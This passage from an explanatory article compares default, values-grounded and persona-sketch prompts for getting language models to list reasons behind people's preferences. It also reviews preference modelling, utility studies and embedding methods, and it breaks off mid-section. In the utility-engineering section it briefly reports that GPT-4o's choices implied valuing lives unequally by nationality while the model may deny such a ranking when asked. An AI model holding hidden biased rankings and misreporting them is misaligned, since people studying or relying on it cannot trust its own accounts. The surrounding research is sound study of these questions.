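# Asking language models for preferences and reasons: default, values-grounded and persona prompts

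## What is being asked when a language model is asked for preferences and reasons?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one as a chatbot. Researchers also use these models to study preferences by asking a model to choose between two options or to explain why someone would choose either one. Prompting a model to state or show preferences, or the reasons for them, is called elicitation.

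A prompt can ask for people's tastes in short, general terms, ask which values or life experience would lead someone to a choice, or ask for a written portrait of the person behind each reason. These prompts differ in framing, the part of a prompt that sets the standpoint for the answer. To compare framings, a reader first has to know whose preferences the researcher wants to learn about, which varies between researchers.

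### Three tasks that look alike

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses *Meet the Spartans* (2008), a parody, as an example of a film with little emotional depth, and *The Color Purple* (1985), a drama, as an example of one with a lot.

In an informant task, the model reports what various people might prefer and why. For example, a researcher might tell it to imagine a crowd of viewers and list reasons why some would pick the parody and others the drama. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this kind of task. They ask for five reasons on each side and never ask which film the model likes. The model's answer can be right or wrong, since a researcher could check it by asking the viewers.

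The researcher can also describe one viewer, such as a retired teacher who likes long family sagas and can't bear slapstick, and ask the model to choose a film as she would. In this stand-in task, the model answers as if it were a particular person or a member of some group. The answer is right if the teacher would have chosen the same film. Some decision software uses a version of this task. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes systems in which a person writes down what they like, a model converts the description into scores or comparisons, and a program acts on those.

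In the own-preference task, the researcher asks the model which of the two it prefers, A or B, without giving it a person to imitate. No viewer's taste could prove the answer wrong, so the researcher can only check whether it is consistent with the model's other answers and its other behavior.

The three prompts can produce different results even when they share nearly every word. If a model always picks *The Color Purple* for itself, that is little evidence of how well it can explain the appeal of the parody, just as a critic who loathes parodies may write very well about why audiences enjoy them. A good list of reasons also isn't enough to tell what the teacher would choose, because it leaves out how much each reason matters to her.

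### Preferences, reasons, and what a choice gives away

A preference is a ranking, such as one film over another. A reason makes the ranking understandable by pairing a feature of the film with a taste or priority that makes the feature matter. People can have the same preference for different reasons. A teacher may choose a drama for its emotional weight, while her neighbour chooses it for its period setting and would happily watch a parody set in the same decade.

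A choice alone doesn't show which reason led to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would assume that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but a statistical model given only the choice has no grounds for ruling out alphabetical order. A list of reasons helps because it provides guesses about which differences people care about. One can distil these guesses into preference dimensions, which are named qualities, such as emotional depth, that options have to varying degrees and that people value differently.

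In the informant task, a reason is a hypothesis about other people, while in the own-preference task it would be an account of the model's own choice. There are grounds for distrusting such accounts. Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. In work on language models, a stated preference usually means the model's answer to a general question about what it prefers, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its specific choices.

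Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated preferences with those revealed by their medical decisions. Four models read patient cases and chose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer. They separately estimated the probability of the illness. The researchers used these decisions and probabilities to infer how heavily each model would have to weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral for its decisions to make sense. They then asked the models directly for these weights. The stated weights matched 24% to 60% of actual decisions, depending on the model and on whether the question concerned the domain in general or a specific case. The revealed weights matched 61% to 82%.

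The comparison slightly favors the revealed costs, because the fitting procedure chooses them to explain the decisions. But the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched the decisions only 24% to 28% of the time, while a random pick among three actions would match a third of the time.

### From picks to numbers

Choices are noisy. The same viewer won't pick the same film every evening, and a chatbot that samples its words at random may not repeat itself either. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model deals with this by giving each option a single number, its utility, and letting the gap between two utilities fix the chance of each choice:

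P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the utilities and e is about 2.718. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. If *The Color Purple* has a utility of 1.5 for the teacher and *Meet the Spartans* has 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so she picks *The Color Purple* on about 73 evenings in a hundred. A gap of 2 raises the probability to 88%. Adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap.

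In practice, analysts collect many choices and use the formula to find the utilities that would have made those choices most probable. Wojtowicz and colleagues model each option's utility as a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the option, and they estimate the weights for a person. Yamin and colleagues use a similar formula that handles three actions and has expected costs in place of utilities. They note that the overall scale is arbitrary, because doubling both the noise and every cost leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between costs are informative.

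The model can't represent circular preferences. If a chooser reliably takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, no three numbers will fit those choices. A good fit to a large set of choices is therefore some evidence that a single ranking underlies them.

### Utility engineering

The best-known own-preference study rests on that inference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, running from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact. They presented these two at a time to 23 models, with the instruction to answer only A or B. Each comparison got twenty samples, ten in either order, so that a habit of favouring the first option would cancel out. The researchers then fitted utilities and tested them on comparisons they had held back. (Their Thurstonian model gives each option a bell curve of utilities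 where Bradley-Terry-Luce gives it a single number, but the idea is the same.)

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-back comparisons for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% for a simulated coin-flipper. They fitted larger models better than small ones. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three options were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1%.

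The contents of the rankings drew more attention than their coherence. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the same model may deny any such ranking when asked directly.

Researchers use the terms "stated" and "revealed" preferences inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues class their forced choices as stated preferences because the prompt asks directly which outcome the model prefers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use much the same method but offer tasks for the model to complete, and they call the resulting choices revealed preferences. Many economists would call a purely hypothetical choice a stated preference. Both studies measure revealed preferences in a looser sense, which contrasts concrete choices with general declarations.

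Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and again found coherent rankings, with utilities that predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then tested whether these preferences affected the models' writing. A model had to produce a piece such as an essay or a translation from Chinese, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, compared the pieces.

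The high-prize text won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers plainly urged the model to do well, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences between texts. Even within the own-preference task, then, a ranking that accurately predicts further choices may not predict effort at all.

A model whose own choices are coherent may not be coherent when it stands in for somebody else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the average numerical judgments that models derive from people's descriptions of their preferences, and finds that it cannot. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 92% result, because a fixed dollar scale is a more demanding standard than a ranking. But the 92% is far from enough evidence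 to trust a model's scores for the retired teacher.

### Measuring how varied a set of reasons is

Because reasons are sentences, comparing them requires a different tool, an encoder. This program turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder that Wojtowicz and colleagues use outputs 4,096 numbers per text.

We can picture each list as an arrow and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle, so it is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For example, with only two numbers per text, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

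The usual summary for a set of texts is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance over all pairs. Suppose a model gives three reasons for choosing a film: a taste for satire, a taste for irreverent jokes, and an interest in history. If the encoder gives satire and jokes a similarity of 0.9, satire and history 0.6, and jokes and history 0.3, subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.4. Ten reasons would make 45 pairs, averaged in the same way.

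The measure is convenient but rather crude. If two of three reasons are identical and the third is at a distance of 0.6 from both, the mean pairwise distance is also 0.4, though the set contains only two ideas. An embedding also mixes content with style, so a long, chatty sentence can be some distance from a terse one that expresses the same taste. This matters a lot when one framing asks for phrases under fifteen words and another asks for portraits.

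### There is no question without a wording

Even after a researcher has chosen a task, a model's answer depends on the prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, using four OpenAI models and four versions of the prompt per scenario. One scenario is the trolley dilemma, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and spares several. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", always offered yes before no, and named the scenario without describing it. When a reformulated prompt removed these features, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. The earlier difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which could have been mistaken for a difference in moral outlook, came from the wording.

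Many rewordings leave a model's preferences largely unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make the same comparisons in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions, and with labels other than A and B. The resulting utilities stayed highly correlated.

Changes that give the model something new to consider, however, can alter its answers. When Yamin and colleagues added to the medical prompt the probability that the same model had estimated earlier, the models deferred less and the costs implied by their decisions shifted substantially. It seems best to think of a model as having a distribution of answers for each context, with some contexts similar enough that their answers agree, rather than one true answer that the right wording would uncover.

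A prompt that doesn't mention a persona still isn't neutral. Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict enormous quantities of text, then shape how it responds to users in a second stage called post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the first stage teaches the model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that the second refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mostly interact with. They say they don't know how complete this account is.

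Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal activity of three openly available models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, recorded its average activity in each role, and computed the main line along which the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. With no role to play, the models were about 3% of the way along the line from the consultants' end. This suggests that the default is a definite character, though emotionally vulnerable users or questions about the model's own workings can draw a model away from it.

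When a researcher asks for a preference without assigning a persona, the answer is therefore the Assistant's preference. Gilg and colleagues found that assigning a persona, an identity from which the model then answers, can change the result. In the informant task, the Assistant is also the one imagining the large and diverse crowd that the prompt calls for. Its own leanings may well influence the crowd it imagines, but testing this requires comparing the imagined reasons with those of real people, which a study of the model's own preferences can't do.

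## How do the default, values-grounded and persona prompts differ?

Wojtowicz and colleagues print three versions of their request for reasons in an appendix to *From Weights to Words*. They used the default prompt in every run they report. Users of their software can switch to the values-grounded or persona-sketch prompt, both of which the paper includes "for completeness".

They print no reasons produced by the values-grounded or persona prompts. They say the released data consist of participants' answers and the results of runs in four domains (moral dilemmas, films, wines and chatbot responses), all using the default prompt. The release also contains the wording of all three prompts, so anyone with a suitable model could generate the missing reasons. Without those reasons, a comparison has to start from the instructions.

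### What the prompts have in common

Each prompt presents two options and tells the model to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between them. The model then lists five reasons why someone might choose A over B and five why someone might choose B over A. Wojtowicz and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of options in each domain, which makes about a thousand reasons per domain.

All three prompts require general reasons. They describe the pair as a stimulus for thinking of preferences that would apply to many other options of the same kind, and they forbid naming the options or judging their quality. The default prompt gives "It has better acting" as an example of a bad reason. Nearly everyone likes good acting, so this reason does little to explain why two people would choose different films.

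The three prompts in *From Weights to Words* all set an informant task, in which the model is not asked about its own values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets an own-preference task. Its prompt describes two observations about the world and continues, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only A or B, though a second version lets it reason first.

This also holds for the persona-sketch prompt, despite its name. When researchers assign a persona, they describe a person and the model makes a choice. In the persona-sketch prompt, the choice comes first, and the model then infers what sort of person might have made it. The resulting sketch can be a sensible explanation of the choice but a poor basis for predicting one. For example, most people who choose a four-hour silent film may be film students, even though most film students would choose something else.

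### Where the instructions diverge

| Instruction | Default | Values-grounded | Persona-sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people in the crowd differ | Different reasons | Different reasons rooted in personal values and life experiences | Different reasons |
| Content of each reason | A single preference or taste | The kind of person, and why their values or life experience lead to the preference | Mindset, background, motivations and deeper priorities |
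| Length | One sentence, under 15 words if possible | One or two sentences | Two or three sentences |
| Opening words | Free | A phrase like "A person who..." or "Someone with..." | Free |
| One concept per reason, no contrasts | Required | No such rule | No such rule |
| What has to carry over to other options | A taste or priority | A value or priority | A trait or priority |
| Sample answers | Three, about films | Two, about health or treatment | Two, about health or treatment |

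The default prompt does refer to people and values. The model has to give a preference that would appeal to "a particular type of person", and one sample answer is "Values historical authenticity and period detail". But the model doesn't have to describe that person or explain where the taste came from.

The persona-sketch prompt differs from the values-grounded one in more than length. The values-grounded prompt rewrites the description of the crowd to mention values and life experience, so the model reads about them before it sees either option. The persona-sketch prompt keeps the default's description of the crowd and never uses the word "values". It asks about priorities and motivations, which may amount to the same thing, but a model could also answer by giving just a temperament and a job.

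The values-grounded and persona prompts both drop the default's rule that a reason must state a single concept. Under that rule, "Preference for humor over horror" is a bad reason, because the model has already indicated which option the reason favors and only needs to name the appealing quality. The rule suits Wojtowicz and colleagues' aim of finding preference dimensions, since a reason that names one quality is already close to being a dimension. Without the rule, a single reason can contain two or three preferences, and someone has to decide later which of them counts.

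The persona-sketch prompt also makes two demands that are hard to meet together. Each reason must "paint a vivid picture of who this person is", but it must also be general enough to carry over to other choices. A vivid picture needs particulars, which don't transfer well. The prompt's own sample answers are vague. One describes a person with a results-oriented mindset and a worldview "shaped by professional or academic environments", which would fit people in many professions. Neither sample gives an age, job or town. The wording alone doesn't determine whether a given model will imitate the samples and describe types of people, or follow the instruction to be vivid and invent specific characters.

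The prescribed opening of the values-grounded reasons, "Someone with", may affect which reasons the model gives. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so this opening makes it describe a kind of person before it states what that person prefers. The default's sample answers start with the preference, and the persona samples start with an outlook and then interpret it ("This reflects...", "This suggests..."). Starting with a person may lead the model to familiar social types, while starting with a preference may lead it to features of the two options. If so, the prompts would produce different ideas, apart from any difference in depth. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't test this.

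### One dilemma, three prompts

The moral dilemmas in *From Weights to Words* come from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a collection of 1,360 everyday conflicts built with GPT-4. Each conflict has two possible actions and the values at stake in each. One is whether to stay late at work for a promotion, which would mean breaking a promise to help with childcare. Chiu and colleagues describe this kind of choice as weighing values like ambition against trust.

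Option A is staying late, and option B is keeping the promise. The answers below are made up to illustrate the instructions. Each prompt would call for five reasons per side, but one per side is enough to show how the answers differ.

| Prompt | A reason to stay late | A reason to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Drawn to professional achievement and recognition. | Values keeping one's word. |
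| Values-grounded | A person who grew up with money worries may favor professional advancement, because a secure income protects the people who depend on them. | Someone with parents who often let them down may put reliability first, having learned what a broken promise costs. |
| Persona-sketch | They were the first in their family to go to university and feel they still have something to prove. They accept sacrifices now for a payoff later. This reflects a belief that providing for people is a way of caring for them. | They gave years to a demanding career and regret how little they saw of their friends. They now treat small commitments as seriously as large ones. This suggests that they judge a life by its relationships. |

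The default reasons are easy to use. "Values keeping one's word" would apply just as well to repaying a loan or attending a dull party, and it can become a preference dimension with little editing. But the default reasons don't explain why someone would have the preference. "Drawn to professional achievement and recognition" describes both a person who enjoys winning and a person who fears being overlooked, and these two might disagree about whether to take a promotion with a bigger title and less security.

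The values-grounded reasons supply a motive, and in the case of staying late the motive changes the preference. The person with money worries wants security for their dependents, whereas the default reason was about recognition. The dilemma then no longer sets work against family, because both sides are trying to look after the same people. This improves our understanding of the dilemma if some of the people who stay late think this way. But the model invented the money worries and the unreliable parents. The dilemma doesn't mention anyone's childhood, and the model was not given a particular person to describe.

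The persona sketches add more possible reasons and more invented detail. The person who stays late wants to prove themselves, is willing to wait for rewards, and believes that providing is a form of care. Any of these could be the reason for the choice. The university degree is invented and explains little about the choice, since plenty of people without one have something to prove. In the other sketch, the demanding career and the neglected friends are also invented, and the preference for keeping one's word has become a remark about small commitments in the middle of a life story.

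An invented detail isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people with unreliable parents are surely strict about promises, but it can reduce the number of people the reason describes. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people who would keep the promise do so because they value keeping their word, and that a quarter of those 40 had parents who often let them down. The default reason fits 40 people and the values-grounded reason fits 10. Each further detail can only lower that number or leave it unchanged, so a persona sketch makes a narrower claim than a short reason, even when it sounds more convincing.

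A detail may still be useful if it helps the model generate a preference that it would otherwise have missed. A researcher can then discard the detail once the preference is written down. Wojtowicz and colleagues' software would remove much of this detail automatically, because a later step merges the reasons under labels of five to ten words.

The values-grounded prompt has one clear advantage over attaching values to actions. In another *DailyDilemmas* dilemma, a guest dislikes the dish a friend has cooked. Chiu and colleagues link eating the dish with care and refusing it with honesty. But the care is the friend's, shown in preparing the meal, while the honesty is the guest's. So a value at stake in an action isn't automatically the chooser's reason for taking it. The values-grounded prompt avoids this ambiguity by asking how the values of the person who has the preference lead to it.

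An actual run would be less tidy than this example. The software samples pairs from a pool of 300 actions by the distance between their embeddings, so a pair could join actions from two unrelated dilemmas, such as staying late at work and eating a disliked dish. It's hard to write a life story that explains that choice, but fairly easy to name a preference for ambition or politeness. The prompts also ask which action people "prefer", whereas participants in the paper's experiment judged which was "more ethical or understandable". A person may prefer to stay late while thinking it less ethical. Because persona sketches focus on motives, they seem likely to end up describing what people would do, which could be a drawback if the aim is to learn how people judge the actions.

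### What else changes along with the framing

The three prompts differ in many ways. If the persona sketches were more varied than the default reasons, the personas would therefore be only one of several possible explanations.

The prompts differ most obviously in the length of their sample answers, which are five or six words for the default, 17 and 20 for values-grounded, and 25 and 28 for persona. Embeddings pick up more than the preference itself, so two persona sketches of people who want the same thing could have distant embeddings because one mentions a university and the other a demanding career.

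Some evidence suggests that how much a model writes can affect which values appear in its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models the *DailyDilemmas* scenarios in two forms. In the short form, a model picked one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. The researchers estimated the weight of each value with TrueSkill, which rates individual players from the results of team games. They treated the values as players, and those linked to the chosen action as the winning team. In the long form, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its most preferred values, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

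The short and long forms gave value preferences that correlated only weakly. Length alone may not explain this, because the researchers also switched from counting choices to reading the order of arguments. Their comparison among the long answers avoids this problem because it uses one method throughout. Preferences from the ten- and twenty-argument versions agreed with each other better than either agreed with those from the five-argument version.

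Nair and Wang used an own-preference task and varied the number of arguments, while the three prompts of Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the number of reasons fixed and vary the length of each. Nair and Wang's models are also now old and had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). We therefore can't estimate from this study how much length would matter here, but its results make it unsafe to assume that length is harmless. Nair and Wang also found that models tended to write less specific arguments for the values they ranked higher. If something similar holds in the informant task, a detailed sketch is not evidence that the preference behind it is common or strong.

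A question about values can be answered briefly. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gives the model an everyday dilemma with the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and asks it to name, in one to four words, the single most dominant core value behind each choice. For the childcare dilemma, the model might answer "career growth" and "family commitment". These answers are shorter than many that the default prompt would allow, and they don't refer to a kind of person or to life experience. The values-grounded prompt, by contrast, changes the topic, introduces a person and lengthens the answer all at once, so if it did better or worse than the default, the word "values" might have had little to do with the difference.

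Sentence form could have the opposite effect. Ten reasons that all begin with "A person who" or "Someone with" share some wording, which would tend to make their embeddings more alike. Since extra length could raise the measured variety, even the direction of the combined effect is hard to guess. The values-grounded samples are also hedged ("may prefer", "may be drawn to"), whereas the persona samples state flatly what the person is like. A human reader might take the flat statements as more confident, though the model has no better grounds for them.

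The sample answers are perhaps the most troublesome difference, because models often imitate examples. The default prompt's samples concern satirical humor, slow-building tension and period detail, while those in the other two prompts concern measurable outcomes, chronic illness and the body's ability to heal. As printed, the samples stay the same whatever the options are, so in a run on films only the default prompt would have relevant examples. In a run on moral dilemmas, none of the three would, which makes that comparison somewhat fairer.

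The film samples in the default prompt evidently didn't dominate the results when Wojtowicz and colleagues used it on moral dilemmas. The ten dimensions they obtained include privacy, financial prudence and social harmony, and none concerns comedy, suspense or historical settings. For chatbot responses, one of the fifteen dimensions is "Historical Context". It might come from the sample about historical authenticity, or the responses might have varied in how much history they contained. The published material doesn't show which explanation is correct.

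The health samples have their own slant, because the first sample answer in both alternative prompts describes someone who favors measurable results. If the values-grounded or persona-sketch reasons featured many data-minded pragmatists, the sample answers would be the first explanation to suspect, before any general tendency of models to imagine such people. A researcher could easily test this by replacing the health samples with film samples of the same length and running the prompts again.

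## What are the reasons used for, and how well has the default prompt worked?

Wojtowicz and colleagues collect reasons so they can work out what a particular person likes from a few choices. This is hard because any two films, wines or actions differ in many ways.

### Many explanations fit the same choice

Suppose a program describes each film by two numbers, one for emotional depth and one for humor. *The Color Purple* is 2 points higher than *Meet the Spartans* on depth and 2 points lower on humor, and the retired teacher picks it. Her weights could be 1 for depth and 0 for humor, 0 for depth and −1 for humor, or 0.5 for depth and −0.5 for humor. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, all three sets of weights produce a utility gap of 2, and therefore an 88% chance of the choice she made. Her choice is equally consistent with loving serious drama and with just disliking jokes.

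Another choice can help distinguish the three sets of weights. If one film is 2 points higher than its rival on both depth and humor, the sets give utility gaps of 2, −2 and 0, so her answer will favor some of them over others. But the encoder outputs 4,096 numbers for each real description, and each participant in the experiments made only 20 choices. Any weights that fit those choices can be changed in at least 4,076 independent ways without altering the predictions for those choices.

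Statisticians usually deal with this by preferring small weights, which in the two-number example splits the credit evenly between depth and humor. With 4,096 numbers, this preference gives a little credit to every difference, including those no viewer would think to mention.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that if two features always occur together, collecting more choices can't separate their effects. In one of their examples, chatbots answer work-related questions in a formal tone, so the data contain little evidence about how people would react to informal answers to those questions.

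What people choose can also differ from what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that orders more of whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has been keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with large bags, and the owner eats those too. The pantry predicts very well what its owner will eat, but it is wrong about the owner's preferences. The paper argues that better prediction won't fix this without some understanding of how mental states lead to behavior.

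Wojtowicz and colleagues answer that language models have already learned much of this understanding from human writing and will give sensible explanations of a choice if asked for them in words. That seems right, but the default prompt asks only for preferences and tastes, never habits or lapses of will. It can therefore help show which quality of a film mattered, but it would not help the owner of the pantry.

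### From a thousand reasons to ten dimensions

The weights-to-words method starts from the thousand reasons that the default prompt yields for 100 pairs of options. The software draws the pairs from three bands of embedding distance, so that some pairs hold similar options and others hold contrasting ones. All the language-model steps use Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025.

The same model then merges the reasons into about 50 themes. Each theme gets a short label, a count of the reasons that express it, and a list of those reasons. The instructions for this step are to merge aggressively but keep distinct preferences separate.

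Next, the model condenses the themes into preference dimensions. It receives the most frequent themes, up to eight per dimension. Ten dimensions allow 80 themes, so a list of 50 would be included in full. The default prompt's rule against contrasts also applies to dimensions, so "humor versus horror" wouldn't qualify. The model describes the low and high ends of each dimension, with examples. For moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues had the model propose a larger pool of dimensions and kept the ten along which the options' embeddings varied most. They used 15 dimensions for wines and for chatbot responses.

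The names of the qualities aren't enough to make predictions, so the language model also judges how much of each quality the options have. It compares two options at a time and answers that one has more of the quality or that the difference is negligible. Each option is in about 30 comparisons for each quality. The software poses every comparison twice, with the order reversed, and discards it if the two answers conflict. A Bradley-Terry-Luce model then turns the remaining judgments into scores, which measure how funny a film is, for example, rather than how much anyone likes it.

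The last step connects these scores to the embeddings. For each dimension, the software looks for a list of 4,096 weights, v, that recovers an option's score s from its embedding φ. It uses ridge regression, which picks the v that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (s − v·φ)² + α‖v‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the options. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and α sets how much this part counts. Without it, 4,096 weights could reproduce the scores of 100 films perfectly and still predict the next film's score badly. The software chooses α by checking how well the weights fitted with each candidate value predict the scores of options left out of the fit.

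The resulting v is a direction in embedding space, and moving along it should mean more humor, or whatever else the dimension names. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked these directions against a simpler method, which takes the direction from the average low-scoring option to the average high-scoring one. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.83 for the moral dilemmas and 0.56 to 0.70 for the films, so the methods broadly agree.

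Ten such directions reduce the difference between two films from 4,096 numbers to ten. This step, called projection, discards any difference between the films that lies outside those ten dimensions. Fitting ten weights to 20 choices still gives rough estimates, but it's no longer hopeless.

Discarding so much can help or hurt. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied three tasks in which models trained on preferences gave weight to the wrong features. Removing the irrelevant features fixed some of the errors, but the models also performed poorly when they lacked data on some of the features that mattered. Projection could cause the same problem if a thousand reasons fail to mention something that people care about.

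### How much the dimensions capture

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure the dimensions in three ways. One is coverage, the share of the total variation in differences between options that lies along the dimensions. They compare it with the highest coverage that any set of the same number of directions could achieve. They get this maximum from principal components analysis, a standard procedure that finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, without using a language model or naming the directions.

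Independence is the share of a dimension's variation that the other dimensions can't predict. With two dimensions, it equals 1 minus the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an independence of 0.75. A value near 0 means the dimension is redundant.

| Domain | Options | Dimensions | Coverage | Share of the best possible coverage | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
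| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.876 |
| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.835 |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.902 |
| Chatbot responses | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.540 |

Even the best possible ten directions for the moral dilemmas would reach a coverage of only about 26%, so 15% is better than it sounds. A set of dimensions could also capture most of what viewers care about and still have low coverage. A film's embedding comes from a short text with its title, genres, director, leading actors and a plot summary, and it varies with all of these, even the wording of the summary. Encoders mostly learn to place texts on the same topic close together, whether or not the same people would like them.

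Low independence is more worrying, because it brings back the problem that the dimensions were supposed to solve. Among the chatbot responses, the other 14 dimensions predict 62% of the variation in "Practicality", which is unsurprising since they include "Actionability" and "Efficiency". If someone keeps picking practical answers, it would be hard to tell which of these three dimensions explains their choices.

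### Predicting people's choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the moral dilemmas and films on people in two preregistered experiments, with 450 and 449 participants from an online panel. They evaluated the wines and chatbot responses only by computer. The reasons come from an informant task, but the experiments don't test them directly. Participants made their own choices, which a statistical model predicted from the dimensions. No language model stood in for a participant or made choices of its own.

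After five practice rounds, each participant made 20 choices. In the film study, they picked the film they would rather watch right now. For each participant, the researchers fitted weights to 19 choices, predicted the one left over, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice. They chose the fitting settings using other participants' data.

About a third of the participants, 153 for dilemmas and 152 for films, made choices but gave no feedback on what the model inferred. For them, the ten dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, or about one and a half more correct predictions in 20. With the settings fixed before the experiments, the gains were 7.3 and 4.6 points. Participants also rated the predictions made with the named dimensions as more accurate, by 1.46 and 2.17 points on a six-point scale.

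This is good evidence that the pipeline finds something real about how people choose, but random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions would cover on average about 0.24% of the variation among 4,096 numbers, while the named dimensions cover roughly 15%.

Principal components, which are computed without any reasons, are a much tougher comparison. The researchers ran it on all participants, outside the preregistered tests. On films, the named dimensions, built from a thousand reasons, predicted about as well as the principal components, so the reasons add only readable names. On dilemmas, the named dimensions predicted better, so the reasons seem to add accuracy too, even though these dimensions cover little more than half as much variation as the principal components. It makes sense that reasons would help more with dilemmas, since a short description of an action has a topic,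 such as money or family, that may have little to do with whether people approve of the action.

None of these methods could have become very accurate from 20 choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who each cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions, which made the model's assumptions exactly right. Even then, the model predicted only 58.7% of their dilemma choices and 64.7% of their film choices, compared with 52.2% and 55.1% for random directions.

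### Are the reasons needed?

The experiments tested the whole pipeline with one prompt, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the default wording or from the reasons. The released software can also skip the reasons and have a language model propose dimensions directly from a description of the domain. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't use this option in their experiments or report a comparison with it. A language model might well name emotional depth and humor as important qualities of films without first listing a thousand reasons.

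Another approach is to start from choices that people have already made, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did in *What's In My Human Feedback?* with seven collections of human judgments on chatbot responses. They trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two responses using about four features out of a possible 32. They used a language model only after that, to put each feature into words, by showing it five pairs in which the feature was strong. When used to predict which response people preferred, the features improved on guessing by 84% as much as the full embeddings did, and by 67% as much as a language model fine-tuned for the task.

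Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the features. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that the features a statistical method finds in people's choices often correspond to reasons the people would give. The same kind of check could be run on imagined reasons, which this one didn't test.

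Starting from the data can also reveal preferences that a model imagining a crowd might explain wrongly. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation. After looking at examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked.

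Weights-to-words also found a "Sustainability" dimension for chatbot responses. The language model described the typical person at the low end as someone who puts convenience or cost first. That description would be right about the quality but wrong about the motive if applied to the Community Alignment annotators. The model could easily make the same mistake when giving values-grounded or persona-sketch reasons, since both prompts require it to supply a motive.

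Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. The same caution applies to weights-to-words, where a dimension can have a large weight because it tends to occur with something else that people like.

### People preferred summaries that predicted no better

After each choice, the remaining participants gave feedback on three statements about what the choice implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could move it along a five-level scale. For films, the scale ran from preferring to skip a quality to loving it.

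The software averages this feedback into a profile with one number per dimension, written θ̄. It then looks for the weights θ that make the following sum smallest:

−Σ log P(observed choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights make the person's actual choices probable. The second penalizes large weights, and the third pulls them toward the profile. A larger μ makes the fit depend more on what the person said about the statements and less on what they chose.

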